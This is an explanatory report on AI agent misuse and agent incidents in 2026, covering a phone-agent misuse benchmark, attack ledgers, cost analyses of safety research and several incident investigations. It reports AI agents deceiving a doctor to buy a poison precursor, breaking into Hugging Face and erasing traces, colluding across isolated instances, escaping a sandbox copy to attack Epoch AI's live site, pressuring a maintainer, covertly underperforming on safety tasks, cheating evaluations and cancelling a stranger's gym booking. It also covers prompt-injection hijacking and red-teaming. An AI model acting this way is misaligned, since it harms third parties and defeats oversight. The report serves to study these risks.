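*It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a phone. They run in the same loop as other agents, except that the model receives a picture of the screen and outputs a tap, a swipe or some text. They can use any app on the phone, including functions like direct messaging that some companies leave off their websites. Their taps are also harder to recognise as automated than a script running in a browser.

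The Fudan University team counted a task as misuse if completing it would break one of six laws and regulations. They wrote 144 tasks based on official accounts of past violations, then expanded them to 1,381 variations across 27 commercial apps. Harassment and abuse made up 38% of the original tasks, fraud 11.5%, and regulated purchases such as prescription drugs 5.4%. Some other tasks, such as showing off wealth to provoke comparison, would be legal in many countries, so the overall success rate doesn't measure how often agents succeed at serious crimes.

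All the instructions were in plain language, with no wording meant to get around a model's refusals. The researchers checked nine models for refusals on the full set and ran five of them on a real phone, giving each 50 tasks.

| Model | Completed on the phone | Refused on the phone | Cost per task | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM-Phone (open-weight) | 96% | 0% | Runs locally | 89 |
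| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 14% | $0.215 | 320 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B (open-weight) | 78% | 0% | Runs locally | 58 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 78% | 20% | $0.038 | 272 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6% | 76% | $0.121 | 204 |

GPT-5.4, a hosted model, refused most of this work. The small open-weight models refused none of it, either on the phone or in the larger set. Yet when the researchers asked GUI-Owl to judge the same instructions, it labelled 68.8% of them as harmful. Its training had given it some ability to classify bad requests, but this hardly affected what it did as an agent.

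Fraud was among the easiest crimes to automate. In a stricter test that compared each step with a recorded example, almost every model had its highest success rate on fraud, up to 68% for GUI-Owl. Many frauds consist of ordinary actions that agents handle well, such as sending a message or posting contact details. Gemini, Seed-2.0-Pro and GPT-5.4 also refused fraud less often than harassment and abuse, though GPT-5.4 refused about 42% of the fraud tasks in the full set.

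A task cost about 21 cents on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and roughly the same on Gemini. The study's per-task costs all equal the cost of 30 steps, the limit for a run, so shorter tasks should cost less. GUI-Owl runs on a consumer graphics card with no charge per token. At 400 watts and 17 cents a kilowatt-hour, its 58 seconds of running time would cost about a tenth of a cent in electricity.

The researchers also did the 50 tasks by hand, taking 78 seconds each on average. At $10 an hour, that is 22 cents of labour per task. Gemini would save a fraudster no money compared with a worker at that wage, but it would remove the need to find someone willing to do the work. The downloaded model would cut the cost about 200-fold. For these tasks, a further price cut on hosted models therefore matters less than the existence of a small model that anyone can download and keep.

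None of this measures misuse by real offenders. A reviewer approved every action, and the researchers generally blocked the last one, such as pressing "send". The messages therefore never reached the apps' fraud filters or any victims, who might have ignored them. The study counted a bulk job as a success after two completed actions, whereas a fraudster may need thousands before an app closes the account.

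The team did let some purchases go through. Agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ordered and paid for materials that can be used to make explosives. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 gave an online doctor a made-up medical history and bought a prescription drug that is a precursor of a poison. These runs show that the whole process can work, at least for a buyer with a working, funded account.

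### A ledger of published attacks

The fullest public list of real cases is *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website that collects reports of cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI or probably did. Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, explains that the aim was to find out how much attackers use AI, and warns that the list has gaps and errors. By 17 November 2026, the site listed 289 cases.

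| Year | Published cases | AI carried out attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The middle column covers the 25 attacks that AI ran alone and the 67 that it ran semi-autonomously. In the other 197 cases, AI only assisted a person, for instance by cloning an executive's voice for a phone call. Most of the early entries are of that kind and don't involve agents.

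The ledger grades 146 of its 289 cases as "confirmed", which means that the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator says AI was used and has supporting evidence, such as server logs or recovered instructions. Another 110 are "strong", where a security firm or agency inferred AI use from traces such as coding style. The remaining 33 are "suspected". Only 57 of the 289 cases have reports from two or more independent publishers.

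Published cases more than doubled from 2025 to 2026 with six weeks of the year left. But a case enters the ledger only if somebody notices the attack, looks for AI in it and publishes the result:

published AI attacks = AI attacks × share noticed and attributed to AI × share published

If investigators became twice as likely to look for AI and report it, the number of attacks would have needed to rise by only about 10% to produce the increase from 80 to 177. Increased reporting is a weaker explanation for the growing share of attacks that AI ran, because extra attention to AI crime in general should also raise the count of attacks in which AI only helped. That share could still be inflated, because security firms have a commercial reason to publicize an attack that AI ran over one in which a chatbot only corrected the grammar.

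A rise in AI-run attacks also needn't mean a rise in total attacks, since existing attackers may have switched to AI. The ledger has no comparable list of attacks without AI, so we can't tell from it whether the AI-run attacks came from new attackers or from existing ones who switched.

### Asking the victims

Surveys avoid that problem by asking people what happened to them, regardless of who did it or how. Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, compared polls that Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos ran in June and September 2026. The share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident did not detectably increase after the launch of Claude Fable 5, one of the year's most capable public models.

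The sampling method is good because it avoids the usual weakness of online polls, in which people who volunteer differ from those who don't. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes an earlier wave on a different subject, for which Ipsos questioned 2,021 adults from a panel it recruits by postal address and weighted the answers to match the census.

The polls detected no increase, but they could have missed a large one. If each wave had 2,000 respondents and a tenth of them reported an incident, the margin of error on the difference between waves would be nearly two percentage points. The polls could easily miss a rise from 10% to 11.5%, which would mean around four million more American victims. They also cover only three months, starting after agents had become cheap, and they survey individuals, who may never learn that someone broke into their employer's or dentist's systems.

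A larger survey can't fill the gap. Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026) found that 17% of 4,682 American adults had lost money to a scam, including those who later got it back. That figure includes older scams, so even a bad year would raise it only slightly. It also includes scams that involved no AI.

### Rising reports, flat polls

Official counts of cyber incidents did rise in the same summer. *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator* (Martin, 2026) says Britain's data protection regulator recorded 1,371 from July to September 2026, the most in any quarter. New Zealand had its busiest quarter in two years, according to NCSC NZ's *Cyber security incidents hit highest level in two years* (2026). Reports there rose 50% in three months, from 1,129 to 1,694, according to News Wire's *NZ cyber incidents hit two-year high as losses double,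 NCSC* (2026). Reported losses rose from 2.7 million to 5.9 million dollars, and cases that needed the national centre's specialists rose from 92 to 179.

These increases are consistent with a flat poll. New Zealand, which has just over five million people, received 565 more reports than in the previous quarter. That's about one additional report for every 9,000 people, so a poll of 2,000 would most likely miss them all. Organisations also make many official reports, and a successful attack on a company can do great damage without any customer noticing.

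The counts also don't show why reports rose. New Zealand's figure was the highest since the third quarter of 2024, so reports there had reached a comparable level more than a year before OpenClaw existed. The British regulator counts incidents whether or not AI played a part. Security firms, which sell protection against both AI attacks and data extortion, attribute the surge to AI and a wave of data extortion.

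Counts for the first half of 2026 show different trends. TRT Haber's *2026'nın ilk yarısında rekor sayıda "ciddi siber olay" kaydedildi* reports that Clusit, an Italian security association, counted a record 4,911 serious incidents worldwide. *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that the American nonprofit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse counted 1,969 data breaches in the same period, about 10% fewer than a year earlier. The specialists Stevenson interviewed thought that extortion and the use of software flaws had intensified, but that they could not calculate an overall rise because detection had improved, disclosure rules were changing and records were incomplete.

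Counts of victims can be less reliable than counts of attacks. Nearly 80% of the 343 million exposed records in the nonprofit's half-year total came from a single breach of the education platform Canvas. The attackers claimed the breach affected 275 million people, while public filings confirmed about 18,400.

The autumn may have been worse than the summer. International Business Times' *AI-Powered Cyberattacks Are Overwhelming Security Firms, Leaving Hacking Victims Without Help* (2026) cites a Reuters survey that found sharp increases in incidents and growing strain on the firms that help victims recover. One of them, Sygnia, said its October incident total was three times that of a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Cybersecurity Response Capacity Tightens as October Incident Volumes Rise* (2026) adds that other firms stayed near last year's level, so Sygnia may have had an unusual month or unusual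 clients. Both Epoch polls came before October, and repeating them with the same questions would provide better evidence than another firm's caseload.

### More flaws found, but by whom?

The number of serious security flaws disclosed by major software makers has jumped far more than any count of attacks. When a software maker or researcher discloses a flaw, it usually gets an entry in a public register called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Epoch AI tracked the most serious entries from 21 major organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Mozilla. It initially reported more than 3.5 times as many in June 2026 as in the highest month before April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find and exploit flaws by itself.

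Later revisions to the register raised the old record from about 440 to about 490. On the revised figures, Epoch AI (2026) puts June at around 1,550, a little over three times the record, and July at around 2,500, about five times that record.

A disclosed flaw does harm only if an attacker exploits it before it is fixed. Much of the surge in disclosed flaws comes from software makers finding flaws in their own products, according to The Next Web, which cites a Chrome update in which Google staff had reported most of the flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI had also begun using their best models to secure important software before attackers had similar models. The surge is therefore probably the clearest sign so far that defenders are using AI on a large scale.

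Some of the excess may come from people looking harder for flaws rather than from better tools, as Epoch AI acknowledges. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports a smaller excess, 46% above forecast, across the whole CVE register and attributes it partly to changes in how organisations report flaws.

Attackers' use of flaws has grown too, though much less. Stevenson found that by the end of September the American cybersecurity agency CISA had added 246 flaws to its catalogue of those under attack, against 245 in all of 2025. At that pace, the year's total would be about a third higher than 2025's. But The Next Web puts the median delay between a flaw's publication and its known exploitation at 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. With a delay like that, many of the flaws from July's record month wouldn't have reached the catalogue by the end of September.

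The median delay could have shortened even if attackers work no faster, because when the number of new flaws rises quickly, recent ones make up more of those available to attack. For a small firm that installs updates twice a year, whether the delay is 80 or 120 days makes no practical difference.

### Beginners and lone operators

The fear is that cheap agents turn people with bad intentions and no skill into competent criminals. The ledger includes two confirmed cases from early 2025 that fit, one of a person selling "no-code" ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and one of a novice who built malicious programs. It also lists breaches at two Japanese companies, Kaikatsu Frontier and Rakuten Mobile, in which teenagers reportedly used programs they had made with generative AI, but AI's role in those breaches is listed as only suspected.

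The ledger classes AI as an assistant in all four cases. The offenders got help with code they might not have managed alone, and then a person carried out the crime. These cases are evidence that AI makes up for missing skill, but not that a beginner can hand the whole job to an agent.

A case from October 2026 comes closer to that. International Business Times UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) reports that a Chinese-speaking hacker allegedly used autonomous agents to breach more than 100 company websites, at about $50 in tokens per attack. The total would be roughly $5,000, which one person with savings could afford. A "script kiddie" is a beginner who runs other people's tools without understanding them. The headline describes the quality of the attacks, but the skill could have been the hacker's or the model's.

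Other offenders clearly already had resources to draw on. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the security firm SOCRadar found conversations with AI models, stolen passwords and 46 versions of a file-locking program on seven servers that criminals had left open to the internet. The servers' users were affiliates, who carry out attacks with a ransomware gang's software. *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes affiliates who had a person approve the AI's work while they targeted an estimated 62 organisations.

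People like that already had a supplier, a method and probably a way of getting paid. AI may have let them attack more organisations, but it did not bring them into crime. The evidence is also skewed, since investigators could read these conversations only because somebody had carelessly left the servers open.

An attacker's skill may be becoming a poor guide to how dangerous they are. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who studied 832 accounts for Anthropic, report that their results challenge the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication, or range of techniques, indicates the risk they pose. One would expect this if the model supplies much of the technique. However, their sample includes only people who used Anthropic's models and whom Anthropic caught, so it leaves out offenders who run an open-weight model at home.

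### Tools anyone can pick up

A model needs tools to do damage, so a change in misuse might show up in the supply of tools before it shows up in crime figures. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. Stein sorted them into tools that read information, tools that analyse it and tools that change something, for example by sending an email or moving money.

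The third group's share of use rose from 27% to 65% in 16 months. Most of these tools do work of moderate consequence, such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions were growing fast. AI helped write 62% of the new tool packages in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025, so a shortage of programmers no longer limits the supply.

The study offers a method for tracking criminal use more than a finding about it. Stein says password-guessing tools could make crime easier if many people adopted them, and suggests that regulators watch for this. But the study classifies tools using O*NET, an American catalogue of occupations, which has no category for theft. Many tools also have both honest and criminal uses. For example, security testers and intruders guess passwords in the same way. Stein measures use by downloads, which don't show whether anyone ran a tool and don't cover tools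 that offenders keep private.

Miessler's second website covers frameworks made for attacking computers, which security testers use legitimately. Of 154 free ones, 14 have turned up in real attacks by 26 groups, and seven have links to confirmed breaches. Most of the frameworks have no known criminal use, though the index misses attacks that go unnoticed.

Withdrawing a framework after release seems to achieve little. Researchers found 8,427 control panels for ARTEX, an AI hacking framework, exposed on the internet, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). Nine in ten first appeared after the code was removed from GitHub, the site that distributed it, so the removal didn't stop people from installing it. The number of attackers is unknown, because a control panel isn't proof of an attack and one user can show up at several internet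 addresses.

### When the operator is the victim

Hijacking should be counted separately, because the person running the agent means no harm and may lose the most. The ledger includes at least one case, from March 2025, in which someone used fraudulent instructions against an agent called aixbt. Stein cites incidents in which criminals manipulated agents into leaking sensitive information or transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. An agent that reads the open web is more likely to encounter planted instructions, but it can act on them only if it has tools that change things. As more agents get such tools, each hijacking is likely to do more damage, even if hijackings become no more common.

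The number of OpenClaw agents that outsiders have taken over is unknown. Researchers have described how outsiders could do it, including through malicious skills and gateways open to the internet, but counting these weak points doesn't show how many agents were taken over. A malicious skill might never be installed, or it could reach thousands of operators before anybody reads its code. Stein's figures cover a different kind of add-on, so they don't answer the question either.

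A small proportion of malicious skills could still affect many people. If 100,000 operators each installed ten skills on one agent, and one installation in a thousand were malicious, about 1% of operators, or roughly 1,000, would have at least one malicious skill. These numbers are invented, but they show why scanning a marketplace for malicious skills isn't enough to estimate their effect. The marketplace would also need to publish how many times each malicious skill was installed, how long it stayed available, and what permissions the affected agents had.

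Cheap agents increase this risk mostly by attracting operators who have nobody to check their settings, rather than by saving attackers money. Each new operator adds a set of passwords worth stealing. The victim may also have to pay for the tokens the hijacker uses.

### Price or capability?

Prices fell while models improved, so a rise in AI-run attacks doesn't by itself show that lower prices caused it. If price is what holds offenders back, a provider's discounts could increase misuse, but if offenders are limited by what models can do, each new model could increase it, whatever its price.

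Some evidence suggests that misuse depends more on what agents can do than on their price. The ledger includes confirmed cases from May and October 2024 of "LLMjacking", in which thieves use stolen credentials to run hosted models at someone else's expense. Some offenders could thus use commercial models without paying, yet AI did not carry out the attack in any of the ledger's 27 cases from that year. Free access alone does not seem to have been enough to produce such attacks, although the sample is small and the thieves may have wanted the models for other purposes.

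The $50 break-ins suggest something similar. If the same capability had been on sale a year earlier, each attack would have cost about $83 at Zhu's rate of price decline, or $650 at Epoch's. Either is a small amount to pay for access to a company's systems, but attacking 100 companies would have cost $65,000 at the higher price, instead of $5,000 at $50 each. An agent must be capable enough to break in at all, and price then affects how many companies it tries, which is also how price enters the attacker's profit formula.

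A proper test would change either price or capability and hold the other fixed. The simplest case is a price cut on an existing model. If the provider's safeguards stayed the same and misuse rose more than honest use, the price cut would be the likely reason. Zhu found that companies seldom reprice old models, so there are few such cuts to study. Companies often release a better model at the old price, but the release also leads more investigators to look for AI in attacks, which could itself raise the number of cases found.

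DeepSeek's pricing offers another way to test whether price affects misuse, because the company charges twice as much for V4 Pro at peak hours as at other times. If criminals are sensitive to price, their requests should be more concentrated in the cheaper hours than honest customers' requests are, after allowing for time zones. This comparison would measure when criminals work rather than how much crime they commit, so comparing misuse in the days before and after any change in the surcharge would be even more informative.

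Only providers have the records needed for such comparisons. They could publish, without naming anyone, how many abusive accounts they closed each month, which model each account used and how much each spent. No such records exist for open-weight models run on private machines. Investigators who recover an attacker's server could help by reporting the number of tokens used, the failed attempts and the proceeds, as well as the number of victims. Those figures would show whether the attack would still have been profitable at last year's prices.

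## Does cheap access help safety research?

A university group or lone researcher pays the same posted price for a model as a fraudster, so cheap agents might expand safety research as well as crime. People who expect this say that outsiders can check laboratories' results, test models that the big laboratories have little reason to examine, study agents in real use, and do alone what used to take a team. By late 2026 there was some evidence for each of these claims, but the price of a model often wasn't the main obstacle to research.

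### What eight thousand dollars buys

*ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety and security of multi-agent systems, reports its costs in unusual detail. All the experiments, including runs left out of the paper, cost about $7,974. The researchers used hosted models, so they needed no graphics processors and did most of the work on a laptop. For the coding tests, they rented two machines for a combined 544 hours, which cost $294.

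In one coding test, an agent running on GPT-5.4 worked on four software issues while the smaller GPT-5 Nano monitored it. Fifty attempts cost $40.76 on average, of which $39.49 was for the models, so lower model prices directly help with work like this. If the same capability cost 40% less a year later, as Zhu's estimate implies, the test would cost about $25. At Epoch AI's 13-fold rate, it would cost just over $4.

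The researchers also saved work by adapting other groups' openly licensed tests, including OS-Harm from EPFL in Switzerland and Colosseum from the University of Massachusetts.

Outsiders can also examine models that the best-known laboratories, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have little reason to study because they are not responsible for competitors' agents. Transluce, a non-profit research group that makes Docent, a tool for analysing what agents do, publishes reports by volunteers in its *Incident Investigations*. One from October 2026 covers agents running on MiniMax, GLM and Grok models. During benchmark runs, the agents tried to register with the EPA, the American environmental agency, and to get past bot checks. The volunteers did not establish that any bypass had worked. Another report describes searches of newspaper archives that may have been run by agents, but the volunteers could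 not identify the model or the operator.

### Traces in public records

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and left traces on public websites. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reconstructs the attack from that evidence. The eight contributors, most of them from small organisations, found that agents had ignored a warning from Hugging Face, tried to remove traces of their work, and searched the company's internal messages for information about their own evaluation. The group published a redacted dataset so that others could check these findings.

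In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) followed similar activity through a security service that opens suspicious web pages on a user's behalf. Agents with restricted internet access had used the service to reach pages they could not open themselves. The researchers found about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents, and three attempts to hack public data providers, including an Australian government website. The activity went back to at least 6 March 2026, at least two months before any incident already reported. The researchers linked at least some of the activity to OpenAI's agents and released their data.

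A week later, the group's *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* reported failed attacks on a US Department of Education website and on Canada's national archive. The group found no case in these records of agents reaching non-public information.

None of this required a large budget for AI. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours investigating some of the same events, using only public data. With nine authors, that is at most 432 hours of work, or about 11 working weeks for one person. They found that agents had got into staging environments, where developers test changes to a site before publishing them. They could not rule out access to sensitive data, because some of the agents' methods had erased records or made them inaccessible.

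Another team spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating the Hugging Face attack for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The team consisted of two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from the safety group Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. The public traces suggested the same, but METR could also read the agents' written reasoning.

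METR independently checked OpenAI's account of its own agents. This was not a replication in the usual sense, because METR worked from OpenAI's records of events that nobody could repeat.

### Agents that run the experiments

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, that come closer to replacing a team. Each agent worked on one fault in a model, such as deception or a tendency to flatter users. The agents ran experiments in post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves. They raised scores on several safety benchmarks while largely preserving the model's general ability. Giving them initial ideas written by people did not improve their results. The code and benchmarks are public, so another group can repeat the work on its own budget.

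The word "well-characterized" in the title matters because an agent can try one change after another when a benchmark already measures the fault, but somebody first has to decide what counts as deception and how to measure it. The paper also examines whether the agents cheat, for example by secretly using benchmark data in a method that an automated review has approved. Training on that data would raise a model's score without making it safer.

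CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI, has found agents cheating on its tests. It built a tool that uses a language model to search the test logs, and found that some agents had come across the solutions and others had exploited weaknesses in the scoring. A small group could copy the method cheaply, but a person would still have to judge whether a flagged log shows cheating or just an unexpected way of solving the problem.

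An agent may also do worse safety research than it is capable of. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in the newsletter *AI #194* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra covertly underperforms on safety research tasks. An outsider who couldn't detect this might conclude that the research idea was bad.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a more ambitious plan, in which people and copies of one generation of agent work out how to align the next. They then estimate the probability that the new agent isn't scheming, which means pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. The plan requires that the first agent isn't scheming and that each generation is only slightly more capable than the last. It would be harder for outsiders, because they can use only released models while the laboratories already have stronger ones, and cheaper copies of an old agent would not close that gap.

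### Money, logs and time

Money can still be a barrier. METR (2026) estimates that its investigation used about $400,000 in credits for running models, roughly 50 times the cost of all of ORBIT's experiments. OpenAI supplied the credits for free, and METR took no payment. Lower prices would let more groups afford an analysis of that size, but those groups would also need material to analyse.

| Work | Main cost | Access it required |
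|---|---|---|
| ORBIT | About $8,000, mostly for hosted models | Models on public sale |
| Cable and colleagues' first study | Researchers' time | Public records of web scans |
| METR's investigation | About $400,000 in free credits | OpenAI's premises, staff and transcripts |

Redwood Research says OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and allowed unusually heavy use of its models so that the team could analyse the transcripts quickly. The team could not have bought these transcripts.

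Many universities could afford to run a safety review as large as one Anthropic ran in 2026, but none of them has the transcripts. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), the company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. If the flagged transcripts averaged 10,000 tokens, an outsider with access to them could have had GPT-5.6 Luna read them all for about $41,000.

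The same search is good evidence for giving outsiders access, because METR's involvement helped uncover an incident before METR had analysed anything. Anthropic had first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. While assembling material to share with METR, it came across a batch that this scan had missed, which contained a fourth case. The later, much wider search found no others of similar severity.

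The cost of researchers' time also limits the savings. Suppose a study needs $8,000 of model use and four months from a researcher who costs $10,000 a month. Free models would cut the total by one-sixth, from $48,000 to $40,000. Agents save more if they also shorten the four months, but then the researcher spends much of the remaining time checking their work.

Lower prices also don't close the gap between outsiders and laboratories. If a laboratory spends $10 million on model use and a charity spends $100,000, the laboratory can buy a hundred times as much use, and that ratio stays the same if prices fall tenfold. This is another example of the performance effect. The laboratory can also use models that the charity can't buy.

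Outsiders can still be useful without matching a laboratory's output, because checking one doubtful claim can take far less work than producing a whole safety assessment. Cheap access can make such checks affordable. It helps most when they rely on public models or public records, and much less when the evidence is in a company's private logs.

### Weak papers and useful attacks

Agents can also produce research faster than anyone can check it. *pAI/MSc* (2026) describes agents that carry out machine-learning theory projects under human supervision. Producing a full paper costs $100 to $400 and takes 6 to 12 hours. If three reviewers each spent four hours on it at $50 an hour, the review would cost $600, more than producing the paper.

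Suppose a field produces 100 papers a year, half of them sound, and its reviewers accept 90% of the sound papers and 10% of the unsound ones. The field publishes 45 sound papers and 5 unsound ones. Now agents add 900 papers, of which only 5% are sound. At the same acceptance rates, the field would publish about 86 sound papers and 91 unsound ones. It would have almost twice as much sound work, but a reader could no longer assume a published paper was probably right. These numbers are invented, and reviewers might make more mistakes with ten times as much to read.

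Cheap agents can help check papers by rerunning their code or trying their methods on other models. This works if authors publish their code and complete logs, including failed runs. It works less well if the agent that wrote a paper found a way past an automated reviewer, so human reviewers would still need to inspect a random sample of papers by hand.

Safety tests can also help attackers directly. *AgenticRed* (2026) automates red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It acknowledges that its method might make it easier to get harmful material out of models, but expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. With a hosted model, researchers can warn the provider and wait for a fix before publishing, as they do with ordinary software flaws. With an open-weight model, the developer can't fix copies already downloaded, so a published attack may keep working on them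 for years. Researchers can limit the damage by reporting how often an attack succeeds without publishing the exact text used, but this makes the result harder for others to check.

### Permission to test

A researcher testing whether a model will help write malicious software has to ask it to. This looks like misuse to the provider, which may close the account. The researcher might also face legal trouble. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside assessment of AI companies, cites several works on this risk, including a 2024 talk in which Ram Shankar Siva Kumar asked whether telling a model to ignore its safety directions could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. A doctoral student without a large company's lawyers to consult may choose another topic.

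In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to take legal action against researchers who test their models in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and that they protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) supports the idea on the grounds that it would bring more people, from a wider range of backgrounds, into safety research and protect those already doing it.

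Criminals could pose as researchers to get the protection meant for them. Providers could reduce that risk by having a university or another independent body vouch for applicants, and by withdrawing protection from anyone who targets real people or hides results. But vetting favours members of institutions over the independent researchers whom cheap access was supposed to help. An appeals process would help independent researchers more, because anyone whose account was closed could show what they had been testing.

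A safe harbour doesn't give outsiders access to a company's logs, so other proposals would let them examine transcripts and unreleased models. METR's visit to OpenAI shows that this can work at short notice, and Redwood Research called it an excellent precedent. But OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans for fixing the problems. A standing right of access would be stronger than an invitation, as long as it also protected customers' private data.

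A developer that promises not to sue researchers can waive only its own legal claims. The promise doesn't give researchers permission to test anyone else's website, and a test of a model can become an attack on a third party when the model runs as an agent.

### The Trajectory Labs incident

In October 2026, Trajectory Labs, a small company that evaluates AI models, was testing agents' alignment when the agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, the research group behind the price estimates. Trajectory had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to stop or give up. They searched Epoch AI's live website for benchmark answers that did not exist. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) summarises the reports that both organisations later published.

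The agents looked for hidden addresses on the site and attempted an SQL injection, which means entering database commands where a website expects ordinary text. They also impersonated Epoch AI's staff, using real names and job titles. Trajectory had not asked for an attack on Epoch AI, so this was unrequested harm rather than misuse. However, an impossible task and an order never to give up made trouble more likely.

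Trajectory then redirected the agents to a local copy of the website. The agents detected that it was a copy, found the real site's IP address and went back to the real site. This happened twice, which would account for the three events described in Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. The agents did not access any private data.

It is less clear who first noticed the activity, or how. Neely mentions a planted honeypot, a decoy that exposes anyone who touches it, but does not say who planted it or whether it led to the discovery. Trajectory knew enough after the first visit to try to keep the agents away, but they returned.

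Trajectory publicly took responsibility in a report that detailed its failures, including a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch AI published its own account on the same day, 13 November, and proposed that organisations running such tests should, at a minimum, get informed consent beforehand, actively monitor the agents during the test and report fully afterwards. A request for consent would have given Epoch AI a chance to refuse or to prepare. Monitoring matters most when a test starts to go wrong, because a report published weeks later can't stop an agent that is already attacking a website.

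No regulator required either report. Neely argues that each organisation had reason to be open because it knew the other would publish, and compares this with insurers setting safety standards for ships before governments did. Neely accepts that two reports are weak evidence for this, and both organisations also cared about their reputations with other researchers. Epoch AI was an unusually capable victim because it studies AI. A dental practice whose website received the same requests might not notice them, and probably would not know whom to ask.

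Trajectory counts as a small operator here because it ran agents on other companies' models and a single absence left a gap in oversight. Unlike the shop owner, it had expertise in how agents misbehave, but that expertise also led it to run a more dangerous test. Cheap research tools can create the same problem. The agents in *pAI/MSc* can run experiments without a person reviewing the code first, and the paper warns that the system is not a hardened sandbox (an enclosure built to contain a misbehaving program).

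Bigger organisations have made similar mistakes. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. One of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by an outside partner, where a wrong setting had connected the models to the real internet. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test about a fictional company whose name turned out to match a real web domain.

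The larger organisations had more capacity to respond. AISI rebuilt its test environment and monitoring, and Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of transcripts. A three-person group could at least keep its agents off the live internet unless a test needs it, name a deputy who can stop a run, and set a spending limit that automatically ends a run. None of these measures costs much, although restricting internet access would rule out some of the most realistic tests.

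### How to tell whether it helps

A good measure of whether cheap access helps safety research would be how many faults outsiders found that a developer or a second group then confirmed, and how many of those were fixed. This would be better than counting papers, which agents can produce whether or not anyone learns anything. Researchers would also need to report the harm their tests did to third parties and any criminal use of the attacks they published. If confirmed faults rose faster than these harms as prices fell, that would suggest a net benefit, though better models could produce the same pattern even if prices stayed the same.

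A funder could run a trial to separate the effect of money from the effect of access. The funder would randomly assign qualified applicants to receive credits for running models, access to a laboratory's logs, both, or neither. After a year, independent reviewers who didn't know what each project had received would count the confirmed findings, and the funder would count the incidents. If credits alone led to few findings, further price cuts would probably do little for safety research, and funders would do better to press laboratories for access to their logs.

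## Is a person to blame for what their agent did unasked?

Trajectory Labs took responsibility for an attack it hadn't asked for, but it had given its agents an unusually risky task. Most operators give their agents more ordinary tasks. In three cases from 2026, people asked their agents for a place in an exercise class, repairs to free software, or an invitation to a conference, and got something they say they never wanted.

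Blame here means moral blame, the judgement that someone acted badly and deserves criticism for it. It can differ from legal liability, since a court can make people pay for harm that wasn't their fault, and plenty of bad behaviour is legal.

### A place in the pilates class

Andrew Bird, who works in the AI business in Melbourne, wanted to get into a pilates class that was often overbooked. *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates* (Tidy, 2026) reports that he gave the job to an OpenClaw agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had already handled his email, calendar and restaurant bookings. The incident happened in April and became public in August, when the Australian broadcaster ABC reported it.

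The agent found a way to book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed, and told Bird. Bird was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. It replied that it had cancelled the place of the person at the top of the list, so Bird was now third.

According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the booking system checked a user's identity when they booked a class or joined a waiting list, but not when they cancelled. The agent could therefore remove a stranger, but couldn't put them back when Bird told it to undo the change. The stranger would have to rejoin at the back of the list, and nobody appears to have contacted them. Bird then had the agent draft an email telling the software provider about the flaw, and approved it before it was sent.

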